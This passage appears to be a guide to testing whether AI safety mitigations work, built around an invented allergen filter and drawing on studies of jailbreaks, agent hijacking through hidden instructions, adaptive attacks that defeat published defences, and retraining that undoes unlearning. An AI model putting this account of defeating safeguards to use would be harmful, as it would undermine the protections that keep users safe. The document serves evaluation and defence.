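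3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, for example from red teaming, fixed datasets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather evidence themselves or assess what the developer gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because a new jailbreak may defeat a safeguard that worked on the day of release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan are enough. The developer writes a justification, shows it to outsiders for criticism and, ideally, publishes it with any sensitive parts removed.

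The steps also suit the allergen filter, although it isn't a safeguard. The company might require that the planner never show a user a dish containing an allergen on that user's list, provided the user spelled the allergen recognisably. The company should write down the spelling condition before the test, so that nobody can later explain away a failure as a spelling mistake.

Collecting the evidence is the hardest part. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* reports that developers have no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective. AISI's outline lists kinds of evidence but doesn't call for a baseline or specify how large an effect a developer should find. AISI has since published an example of the final justification in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. Researchers have learned much of what they know about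 collecting good evidence from mitigations that looked effective until someone tested them differently.

### Measuring with and without the mitigation

The company can easily get a baseline for the allergen filter by switching the filter off. It can also save each recipe as the model wrote it and then run that same recipe through the filter, so that chance differences between two runs don't affect the result.

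A developer can't turn off a mitigation that it has trained into a model to get a baseline for comparison. For such cases, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, define the baseline as a model that refuses no requests. A developer that trains a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process may never have had such a version. In that case it has to make one, for instance by training the finished model to comply, and check that the extra training didn't change what the model knows. When Bowen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 3 models, refusals became much rarer and scores on a chemistry test held up.

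A test will underestimate a safeguard's effect if the baseline model already has part of that safeguard. Meta described some models in its cybersecurity tests as having no guardrails, but Bowen and colleagues point out that these models still refused some requests.

Bowen and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, want AI companies to report results from both versions of a model. They distinguish four possible outcomes:

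| | The guarded model refuses dangerous requests | The guarded model complies with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| The unguarded model shows no dangerous ability | Probably safe to release, even for download | May be safe to release, but needs better safeguards before a more capable model comes out |
| The unguarded model shows dangerous ability | May be safe as an online service if nobody can steal or retrain the model | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

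They illustrated the idea on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Since they had no access to unguarded versions, they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which are mild enough that guarded models almost never refuse them. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as requests that someone planning a chemical weapon might make, and kept the 39 that a filter program classed as unsafe.

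GPT-4o and o1 got 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions right, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three complied with 10–15%. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen and colleagues set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. By those thresholds, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any release, and o1 might be safe as an online service. They call the thresholds arbitrary. If the knowledge threshold were 80%, none of the four models would count as dangerous.

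The illustration shows why both numbers are useful, but it doesn't measure the effect of any safeguard. Both numbers come from models with safeguards, and from different questions, so we can't subtract one from the other. A direct test would put the same 39 requests to each model with and without its safeguards, and count how often it complied and answered correctly. The sample is also small, so a difference between 10% and 15% compliance amounts to two answers.

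Judging a safeguard requires measuring both what dangerous knowledge a model has and whether it refuses, though one of these results might be enough for deciding whether to release a particular model. Some people think one is enough because refusals don't matter much in a model that knows nothing dangerous, and a model that refuses reliably can have dangerous knowledge without much risk. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusals are worth measuring even in a harmless model, because a more capable successor may rely on the same safeguards.

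### Held-out failures and a second measure

Engineers who work from examples of a fault may fix only those examples. The company can check for this with held-out failures, which are failing requests that it did not show the engineers.

How the company chooses which failures to hold back makes a large difference. Suppose the red team has collected 120 failing requests. The engineers study 60, and the company holds back 40 that involve the same kinds of fault and all 20 in which the user wrote the allergy in Portuguese. The finished filter stops 57 of the 60 failures that the engineers studied (95%), 30 of the 40 similar ones (75%) and 2 of the 20 Portuguese ones (10%). The pooled result, 89 out of 120 (74%), would hide these differences. The 75% is a fair estimate of how often the filter will stop new failures of the kinds the engineers know about, and the 10% shows how poorly it may handle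 faults that nobody has reported yet. If the company had split the 120 requests at random, the engineers would have seen some Portuguese requests, and the held-back set would not have tested the filter on an unfamiliar kind of fault.

Some requests that failed once will pass on a second run even if the engineers change nothing (regression to the mean), so the company should also rerun the held-out failures with the filter off. To estimate the overall failure rate, it needs a fresh sample of ordinary requests.

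Held-out failures also become less useful each time the filter is tested on them. If the engineers keep adjusting the filter after seeing its score, they gradually fit it to the hidden cases without reading them. The company should therefore reserve a final batch of failures to test the version it intends to release.

The scoring rule can favour the fix as well, for instance if the filter and the scoring program share a list of ingredient names.

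A well-known case comes from research on gender bias in *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that an embedding trained on news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured a word's bias by how far it lay along the direction between "she" and "he", then removed that component from words that ought to be neutral. Those words then had no bias by this measure, but that result was guaranteed because the fix set the measure to zero.

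Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested for bias differently. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and had a program sort them into two groups by similarity alone. Before the fix, the groups matched the male and female words with 99.9% accuracy. After it, accuracy was still 92.5%, where random sorting would give about 50%. For a second method, which confined gender to a single number during training and then dropped that number, accuracy fell only from 100% to 85.6%. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "teacher", even though it was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words.

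Gonen and Goldberg also trained a program on 1,000 of the most biased words and had it guess the original bias of 4,000 others. After debiasing, it was still right 89% of the time for the first embedding and 97% for the second. This gave them good grounds for rejecting the claim that the bias was gone, though they didn't measure whether the remaining bias led to unfair decisions, for example in software that sorts job applications.

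The choice of measure still affects results for language models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily people can remove models' safeguards, and compared its main measure of harmful answers with three others. Changes in the main score had correlations of 0.71, 0.66 and 0.54 with changes in the other scores, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. A developer who tried all four measures could therefore report only the one that made its safeguards look strongest.

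The dietitian who checks the meal planner's scoring should not see the filter's ingredient list. If the dietitian and the scoring program disagree about how much the filter helped, the company should trust the dietitian.

### Testers who know about the mitigation

Held-out failures come from attempts made against the planner before the filter was added. An *adaptive tester* knows about the filter and changes approach in response, as a determined attacker would.

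Attacks on image recognition first showed why adaptive testing matters. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting altered pictures, a result that *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) places at the start of a long cycle of proposed and broken defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on an effect that misled standard attack programs but left the model's weaknesses in place, and attacks designed to account for that effect defeated all seven.

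Other researchers heeded the warning and began to attack their own defences adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen defences whose developers had tried this, and got past all of them. No single strategy would have worked against every defence, and the researchers concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated. Their result is a good reason to have outsiders test a defence, because people who have spent a year building it may have run out of ideas for breaking it and have little incentive to look for more.

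The same thing happened with AI agents. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, to make it do harm during a legitimate task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests from January 2025 on an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

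The model was the same in both tests, so the jump from 11% to 81% came entirely from better attacks. A developer who had stopped testing at 11% would have greatly overestimated how much the upgrade helped. But the 81% doesn't prove the upgrade was useless, because the testers built the new attacks for the new model. To compare the two versions fairly, they would have needed to put equal effort into attacking the old one.

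CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised the average success rate on five harmful tasks, from 57% with a single attempt to 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of working on each attempt, practically all of them would have worked at least once in 25. The average was only 80%, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than others. Testers should therefore report the rate for each task, as CAISI recommends, and allow the same number of attempts with and without a mitigation.

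The largest retest of defences for language models so far is less encouraging. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hijacking. Most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero for attackers. Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of them:

| Defence | Attacker's success in fixed or earlier tests | Attacker's success in adaptive tests |
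|---|---|---|
| Two defences that restate or mark the user's instructions | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| A model trained to resist hijacking (MetaSecAlign) | 2% | 96% |
| The most resistant of four filters (PIGuard) | Not given here | 71% |

Another defence relied partly on the attacker not knowing how it worked. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Hundreds of people working together are a stronger test than one attacker, but the result suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on automated attacks alone.

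These rates are close to the worst case. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and, for the filters, access to the filter's own scores. They tested whether a defence could be broken and deliberately did not study how hard it was to break. A defence that fails 96% of the time against such an attacker may still stop an unskilled one, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can block unsophisticated attacks. To measure how hard a defence is to break, testers would have to record how long attackers need with it and without it.

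Even when every defence fails sometimes, some can fail much more often than others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but the number of successes varied sharply. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. Testers who reuse attacks built against last year's weaker system are therefore likely to overestimate how safe this year's system is.

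An adaptive tester is useful even for the allergen filter, which no one is trying to evade. The company can show a cook the filter's ingredient list and ask for ordinary requests that the filter might miss. The cook may notice that the list lacks "groundnut", another name for peanut, or a ready-made curry paste. The company should report these discoveries separately from the failure rate on ordinary requests.

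### Whether the effect lasts

A mitigation that passes all these tests can still fail months later. How it might fail depends on what people can do to the system. If the model is *open-weight*, anyone can download it and retrain it.

The clearest evidence comes from *machine unlearning*, a set of methods meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight such methods to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a Llama 3 model. The original model got 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions right. After unlearning, the scores were between 24% and 32%, about what guessing would give. Attacks through prompts alone raised them to 39% at most, so a tester who used only prompts would have thought all eight methods worked.

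Che and colleagues then altered the models themselves. For seven of the eight methods, the best such attack brought the score back to between 57% and 71%. Further training could undo unlearning within 16 steps, which is very little by the standards of model training. The eighth method held the score down to 36%, but the model could barely hold a conversation afterwards, and its score on a test of long answers had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12.

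Earlier work supports the same conclusion. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested unlearning methods on knowledge from a model's main training. For every method, they recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy, as long as the unlearning had left the model good at other tasks.

Further training can restore unlearned knowledge even when nobody intends it to. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget the names of some invented authors, then trained it further on harmless questions. Training on questions about other authors' names, worded in the same way, brought the forgotten names back. Training on questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces or jobs did so much less. A company that adapted such a model for customer service could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.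 Rewording the material in many different ways before unlearning made the unlearning more durable.

Safeguards that make a model refuse aren't much more durable than unlearning when people can alter the model. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including five with additional defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a harm score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while reducing the model's general ability by no more than 10%. They also cite a review that found developers often claimed their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers put the best result at several hundred steps.

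Durability tests can teach a model the thing they are meant to detect. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. Its score on questions about the other invented authors rose as well. The model predated these invented authors, so it could not have learned about them earlier, and the questions must have contained patterns that gave away the answers. In another experiment, a specially constructed prompt raised a model's biology score from 39.9% to 53.8%, although the model had never unlearned anything.

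Testers can control for this by giving the same extra training to a model that never had the knowledge. If that model also reaches the higher score, the training taught the answers. If its score stays low while the unlearned model's score recovers, the unlearned model still had the knowledge before the extra training.

The criticism doesn't show that unlearning works in general. Feng and colleagues themselves describe a case where training on just five examples from outside the forgotten material raised a model's score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. They treat this as evidence of weak unlearning, and five examples could hardly have taught the model a whole field of biology. For safety, it also matters less whether the knowledge was hidden or relearned than whether an attacker could get it with little effort, using material that is easy to find.

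The meal planner's circumstances can change even though nobody outside the company can retrain it. The model's supplier may release an update, supermarkets may introduce new sauces, or an engineer may tidy up the ingredient list and delete an entry that seemed redundant. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists several developments that bear on when to test, including giving users a new form of access and outsiders discovering a new way round the safeguards. Similarly, the company should rerun its tests after every model update, after adding any new feature, such as planning meals from a photo of the fridge, and whenever a user reports a new kind of failure. It should also repeat them every few months in case it has missed a change.

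### What the mitigation costs

The unlearning method that left a model barely able to converse did more harm than good. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a general problem: existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the rest of the model. A method that damages the model may also fail to have a lasting effect. In the tests by Che and colleagues, another method harmed the model's ability to converse almost as badly, and the biology score still returned to 67%.

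Image recognition has a similar trade-off. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, training on attacked pictures has stood up to adaptive testing, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, scales poorly to large models and protects only against the kinds of attack used in training. Some other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only changes too small for the eye to detect, and they need a lot of extra computation.

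The main drawback of a filter is that it blocks some safe answers. Nasr and colleagues note that the filters they studied already raised more false alarms than the other defences, and could catch more of their attacks only by raising even more.

The meal-planning company decided beforehand to accept a filter that blocks no more than 1 in 100 safe recipes. A filter within that limit can still produce many false alarms. Suppose the planner writes 1,000 recipes, of which 40 contain a declared allergen. If the filter blocks half of these and 1% of the safe ones, it blocks 20 dangerous recipes and about 10 safe ones, so about a third of the blocked recipes would be false alarms. In a plan of seven dinners, a user would have about a 7% chance of losing at least one safe dish.

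False alarms may also affect some users more than others. If the 1% rate applied separately to each declared allergen, a user with five allergies would have about a 30% chance of losing at least one safe dinner each week. An average over all users would hide this, and people with many allergies need the planner most. The company should report false alarms by number of allergies as well as overall.

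The test should also record what users end up with. A blocked request might lead to a good substitute, a gap in the plan or an apology. Users who get too many apologies may go back to recipe websites that don't check for allergens. The test should also score complete tasks, such as planning a week of dinners within a budget, because the planner could produce seven safe recipes that don't make a usable plan.

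Blocking also affects how the company should calculate the failure rate. A filter that blocked half of all recipes at random would halve the number of dangerous recipes per request, even though it couldn't recognise allergens. The share of dangerous recipes among those users received would stay the same. The company should report both figures, since a filter that recognises allergens should lower both.

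### The parts and the whole system

The company may add more than a filter. Suppose it also instructs the model never to use a declared allergen. UK AISI accepts evidence about individual safeguards or all of them combined, and the company needs both kinds, which it can get by running four versions of the planner on the same requests:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 4% of requests fail | 2% |
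| With the instruction | 2% | 1.8% |

In these invented results, the filter and the instruction each halve the failure rate when used alone, but they mostly prevent the same failures. Adding the filter to a planner that already has the instruction therefore helps very little. Someone who tested them only separately would miss this overlap and might expect a 1% failure rate from the two together. If the filter blocks many safe recipes, the company might do better without the filter.

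Two filters that each miss 10% of dangerous recipes will together miss 1% only if their misses are unrelated, which people often wrongly assume when they stack filters. If both miss exactly the same recipes, such as those with satay sauce, together they will still miss 10%. Nasr and colleagues got past the model and every filter they tested, even when they combined several filters.

Testing the parts separately can also miss faults in the connections between them. The filter might work when an engineer gives it a recipe and an allergy list, but approve every recipe if the app fails to send it the list.

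The parts can also affect one another. Suppose the planner asks the model to rewrite any recipe the filter blocks. The model may replace "peanut butter, soy sauce and lime" with "satay sauce", which the filter then lets through. If the company had scored only the filter's first decision, it would have counted this case as a success.

Testing the parts still helps to explain a disappointing result. If the filter works when given the right list but the whole planner doesn't improve, the engineers know to look at how the list reaches the filter. The release decision should rest on the test of the whole planner, in the version that users will get.

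### Other explanations for a better result

Even when a company runs the system with and without a mitigation, something else may differ between the two runs. In research on unlearning, the BLUR benchmark had suggested that forgotten material returns more strongly when the new training text is on the same topic. Yoon and colleagues noticed that the sets of training text differed in size. BLUR had used each set once, so the larger sets gave the model more training. When Yoon and colleagues equalized the amount of training and counted the best result for each set, most of the difference disappeared. In a test about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text brought back about as much forgotten material as text about Harry Potter did.

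Human testers can create a false improvement in a similar way. If a red team attacks the planner without the filter from Monday to Wednesday and with it on Thursday and Friday, the testers have less time for the second version and are probably bored with the task by then. Practice could also make them better by Thursday, which would hide a real improvement. The company can avoid both problems by giving each version the same number of hours and choosing the order at random.

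Evaluation awareness is mainly a concern when a mitigation retrains the model. Adding a separate filter doesn't change how the model recognises tests, although a user who keeps getting blocked may look less like a real user to the model.

The company can go through these explanations before it credits the filter:

| What else could explain the improvement | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Easier cases | The second run contains more breakfasts | Use the same requests for both versions, or draw both sets at random from one pool |
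| Cases picked because they had failed | The company reruns only earlier failures | Rerun them without the filter too, and add a fresh sample |
| A changed grader | The company switches to a more lenient model judge | Have one grader mark both sets of answers without knowing which version wrote them |
| A model update | The supplier releases a new version between the runs | Record the version and alternate between runs with and without the filter |
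| Tired testers or unequal effort | The red team attacks the filtered planner last and for less time | Set equal hours and attempts, and choose the order by lot |
| Evaluation awareness | A retrained model recognises the test more often | Compare remarks about testing in both versions, and repeat the test with realistic sessions |
| Familiar cases | The engineers wrote the filter from the test requests | Use held-out failures, including kinds of fault the engineers have not seen |
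| More blocking | The filter stops safe and dangerous recipes alike | Count false alarms, and the share of dangerous recipes among those that users receive |

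## Calculating whether the failure rate fell

Suppose the company has checked for other explanations. It tested the planner on two random samples of 1,000 ordinary requests each. The planner failed 40 times on the first sample, without the filter, and 22 times on the second, with it. (All the meal-planner figures in this section are invented.) The filter seems to have prevented almost half the failures, but some of the difference may be luck. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing test results, notes that when a model is tested twice, its two results can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

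### The difference between two rates

The failure rate fell from 4% to 2.2%, or by 1.8 percentage points. To judge how much of this could be chance, the company needs the *standard error*, which measures how much the result would typically vary if it repeated the test with new samples. For two independent samples, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the standard errors of the two rates. With failure rates p₁ and p₂ and n requests per version, the formula is:

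standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

The standard error of the fall is √(0.04 × 0.96/1,000 + 0.022 × 0.978/1,000) = 0.0077, or 0.77 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured fall of 1.8 points, from about 0.3 to 3.3 points. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true fall. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

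The company had decided to release the filter only if it at least halved the failure rate, which is harder to show than that the rate fell. The measured fall is 45%, and a similar calculation on the ratio of the two rates gives an interval of about 8% to 67% for the fall. The filter very probably helps, but the test does not show whether it halves the rate.

A smaller test might not show that the filter helps. If 4 of 100 requests fail without the filter and 2 of 100 fail with it, the failure rate falls by 2 percentage points, slightly more than in the larger test, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 6.7. These results are compatible with a filter that has no effect or increases failures.

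Even that interval is probably too narrow. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, intervals from the usual formula for a single rate should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the usual formula for tests with thousands of questions but recommend alternatives for small ones. One is a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 4 failures in 100 without the filter and 2 in 100 with it, this calculation gives a 78% probability that the filter lowers the rate. When failures are rare, the company should look at the number of failures as well as the number of requests, because even a test with 5,000 requests may produce only two failures.

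The company can get a more precise answer from the same number of requests by running saved recipes through the filter. Suppose the model writes 40 dangerous recipes in 1,000 requests, and the filter blocks 18 of them. The company scores each request as 1 if the filter prevented a failure and 0 otherwise. To get the standard error, Miller's formula for paired results divides the variance of these scores by the number of requests and takes the square root, which gives √(0.018 × 0.982/1,000) = 0.0042. The interval narrows to between 1.0 and 2.6 points because the results with and without the filter come from the same recipes.

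### How many requests the test needs

The company should work out the size of the test before running it. *Power* is the probability that a test will detect an improvement of a given size if the improvement is real. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of requests needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a fall from 4% to 2%, the company needs 7.85 × 0.058/0.0004, or about 1,140 requests for each version. With the 250 requests it kept for its final test in an earlier example, it would have only about a 26% chance of detecting that fall.

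| True failure rate without and with the mitigation | Requests needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 |
| 4% and 3% | about 5,300 |
| 0.4% and 0.2% | about 11,700 |

The mitigation halves the rate in three of the four rows, but the test has to be far larger when failures are rare. This gives testers a good reason to use requests that are likely to cause failures. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a search for reworded prompts that would make a language model fail. The prompts it finally selected caused failures 20.0% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a comparison group that the search had rated low-risk. A test on such prompts can be much smaller, but it measures the filter's effect only on difficult prompts. The paper states that its figures don't estimate how common failures are among unselected prompts.

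Running each request several times also helps, because it reduces the uncertainty from the model's random choices, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from which requests happened to be in the sample. In an example by Miller with questions of evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

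### Rerunning only the failures

The company could save money by testing the filter only on requests that have already failed, but this can make failures appear to fall even if the filter has no effect. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 requests each fail 2% of the time, and the other 100 fail half the time. Running the full list once produces about 68 failures, 18 from the first group and 50 from the second. If the company changes nothing and reruns those 68 requests, it should expect 18 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.5, or about 25 failures, which is 63% fewer.

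This is regression to the mean. If request i fails with probability pᵢ, then on average Σpᵢ requests fail on the first pass and Σpᵢ² fail both then and when rerun. The second sum is smaller unless every request either always fails or never does. About 43 of the 932 requests that passed the first time would fail if the company reran them too, so a complete second pass would again produce about 68 failures.

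Accepting only requests that have failed twice doesn't solve the problem. About 25 would qualify in this example, and only about half of those would fail a third time.

As with held-out failures, the company should rerun the 68 selected requests both with and without the filter. Without it, 25 fail again. If 13 fail with it, the filter has prevented about half the failures. Comparing the 13 with the original 68 would instead give a reduction of 81%.

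### When nothing fails

Suppose the company sends 300 requests to the filtered planner and none of them fails. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the company could be certain that the planner never fails. Bowyer and colleagues use this case to show that the formula does not always work.

A better approach is to calculate the highest true failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time. If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the rule of three mentioned earlier. For 300 requests, this upper limit is about 1%. To lower it to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 requests with no failures.

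The company can't conclude much about the filter until it compares this result with a baseline, the planner's failure rate without the filter. If the baseline is 4%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 requests when the filter has no effect is about 1 in 200,000. If the baseline is 0.5%, that chance is 22%.

The rule also holds only if the scoring catches every failure. If a model judge misses one failure in five, 300 answers with no detected failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.25%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes a test for whether a model's true failure rate is below a chosen limit when the judge makes mistakes. The test compares the failure rate measured with the judge to an adjusted cut-off, so that an unsafe model is less likely to pass because the judge missed failures.

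### Attackers who can try again

A user who gets a bad recipe has usually made one request. Someone trying to get past a safeguard can make hundreds, and needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Suppose a new safeguard cuts an attack's success rate per attempt from 10% to 1%. That is a 90% reduction, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 99.997%. To keep that chance below 5%, the developer would have to cut the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%.

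With the safeguard, an attacker needs 69 attempts to have an even chance of success, up from about 7. This increase could matter if the developer suspends accounts after 20 suspicious requests, but would make very little difference if an attacker can run thousands of attempts overnight. A developer should report the success rate both for one attempt and for a realistic number of attempts.

The second figure has to be measured separately, because an average doesn't show how requests differ. If the average is 1%, every dangerous request might work 1% of the time. An attacker who tries any one of them 100 times would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Alternatively, one request in a hundred might always work and the rest never. The attacker would then succeed with only 1% of the requests, no matter how many times they tried each one.

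### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the test measures those quantities accurately.

Their main example of violating the first condition is a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival attack. The rival got one response per harmful prompt, while the new attack got 392, from which a scoring program picked the most promising. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the new attack could have scored much higher without being any better per attempt.

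Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending harmful prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any attack and with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one attempt succeeded on 83% of the prompts. A separate study had compared 17 attack methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per prompt, and the best succeeded on 88% of the same prompts against the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that some sophisticated attacks may be little better than repeating the prompt.

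Changing how testers count successes can also make a bad safeguard look good. Suppose a developer reports that attackers achieved 60% of their goals before a safeguard was added and 10% afterwards. If attackers had 25 attempts per goal in the first test and only one in the second, the safeguard may have made attacks more likely to succeed. If all the goals are equally difficult, a 60% success rate within 25 attempts means a success rate of about 3.6% per attempt, which is lower than the new 10%.

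The second condition, accurate measurement, fails if the prompts or the judge are wrong. In the study of 17 methods, one set of ten supposedly harmful prompts concerned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these prompts with OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly break it for one prompt, would be borderline for seven and would be clearly acceptable for two. A high success rate on these prompts is therefore poor evidence that the model is unsafe.

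A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both systems. In an example from the paper, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. It reports success rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of error on the two systems. The paper also cites an attack for which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two Anthropic models. The measured success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

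To compare a system before and after a mitigation, testers should keep the goals, the definition of success and the number of attempts the same. They should also check the judge's errors separately for each version of the system.

### The questions asked and the wider population

The company can use a well-run comparison to learn how the filter performed on its 1,000 recipes, or to estimate how it would perform on all the similar recipes that the planner might write. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls the first result *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*.

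In the paired test of 1,000 requests, the filter blocked 18 dangerous recipes, so the failure rate on those requests fell by 1.8 percentage points. That figure has no margin of error because the company checked every request. The interval of 1.0 to 2.6 points estimates the fall across the wider population of requests that the sample came from. A release decision depends on that wider population, so the company should report the interval, though it covers only requests like those in the sample.

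The two kinds of accuracy need different calculations. NIST's *New Report* explains that the simple formula gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy, because it allows for uncertainty about which questions were chosen. For generalized accuracy, the formula gives valid intervals, though testers can narrow them by running each question several times. NIST also found that two models might differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Similarly, a developer could show that a mitigation helped on the test questions and then claim, without enough evidence, that it helps in general.

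Keller and colleagues recommend considering *generalized linear mixed models*, a standard technique in other fields that AI evaluators rarely use. For the meal planner, such a model might look like this:

log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] = a + b × filter + uᵢ

Here pᵢ is the chance that request i fails, and "filter" is 1 when the filter is on and 0 when it is off. The general failure level is set by a, the effect of the filter is b, and uᵢ is how much harder request i is than an average one. The model is "mixed" because a and b are the same for every request, while uᵢ varies at random between requests. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses this kind of model to compare answers to the same prompts under different conditions, including the use of search.

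Keller and colleagues tested the technique on simulated data and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. When its assumptions fit the data, it gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals.

It can also show where the variation comes from. In NIST's example, a set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks, one with questions about small tables and the other about whether arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but their performance varied more across the table questions. The meal-planning company could use the same distinction to find out whether 40 particular requests always fail, in which case the engineers can study those 40, or whether every request fails 4% of the time.

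The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, for example that the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve. NIST says there are some ways to check the models' assumptions. The managers want to know the change in the overall failure rate, but b is the change in the logarithm of the odds of failure for a given request, so the company also has to convert the result.

### Related prompts

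Most of the calculations above assume that each case provides separate information. This is false if the company writes 100 basic requests and rewords each one ten times. If the planner treats satay as peanut-free, all ten versions of the satay request may fail.

Statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of related cases in each group, and ρ measures how alike their results are. It is 0 if cases in a group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always pass or fail together. If ρ is 0.3 for the ten versions of each request, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 1,000 requests provide about as much information as 270 unrelated ones. This multiplies the standard error by the square root of 3.7, or about 1.9. If this applies to both samples in the original comparison, the same failure counts give a wider interval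 for the fall, from −1.1 to 4.7 points instead of 0.3 to 3.3, and the wider interval includes zero.

In real benchmarks the loss can be larger. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from a school mathematics set that contains many variants of each template. When the problems came from 100 different templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points, but the usual 95% intervals hardly changed in width and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

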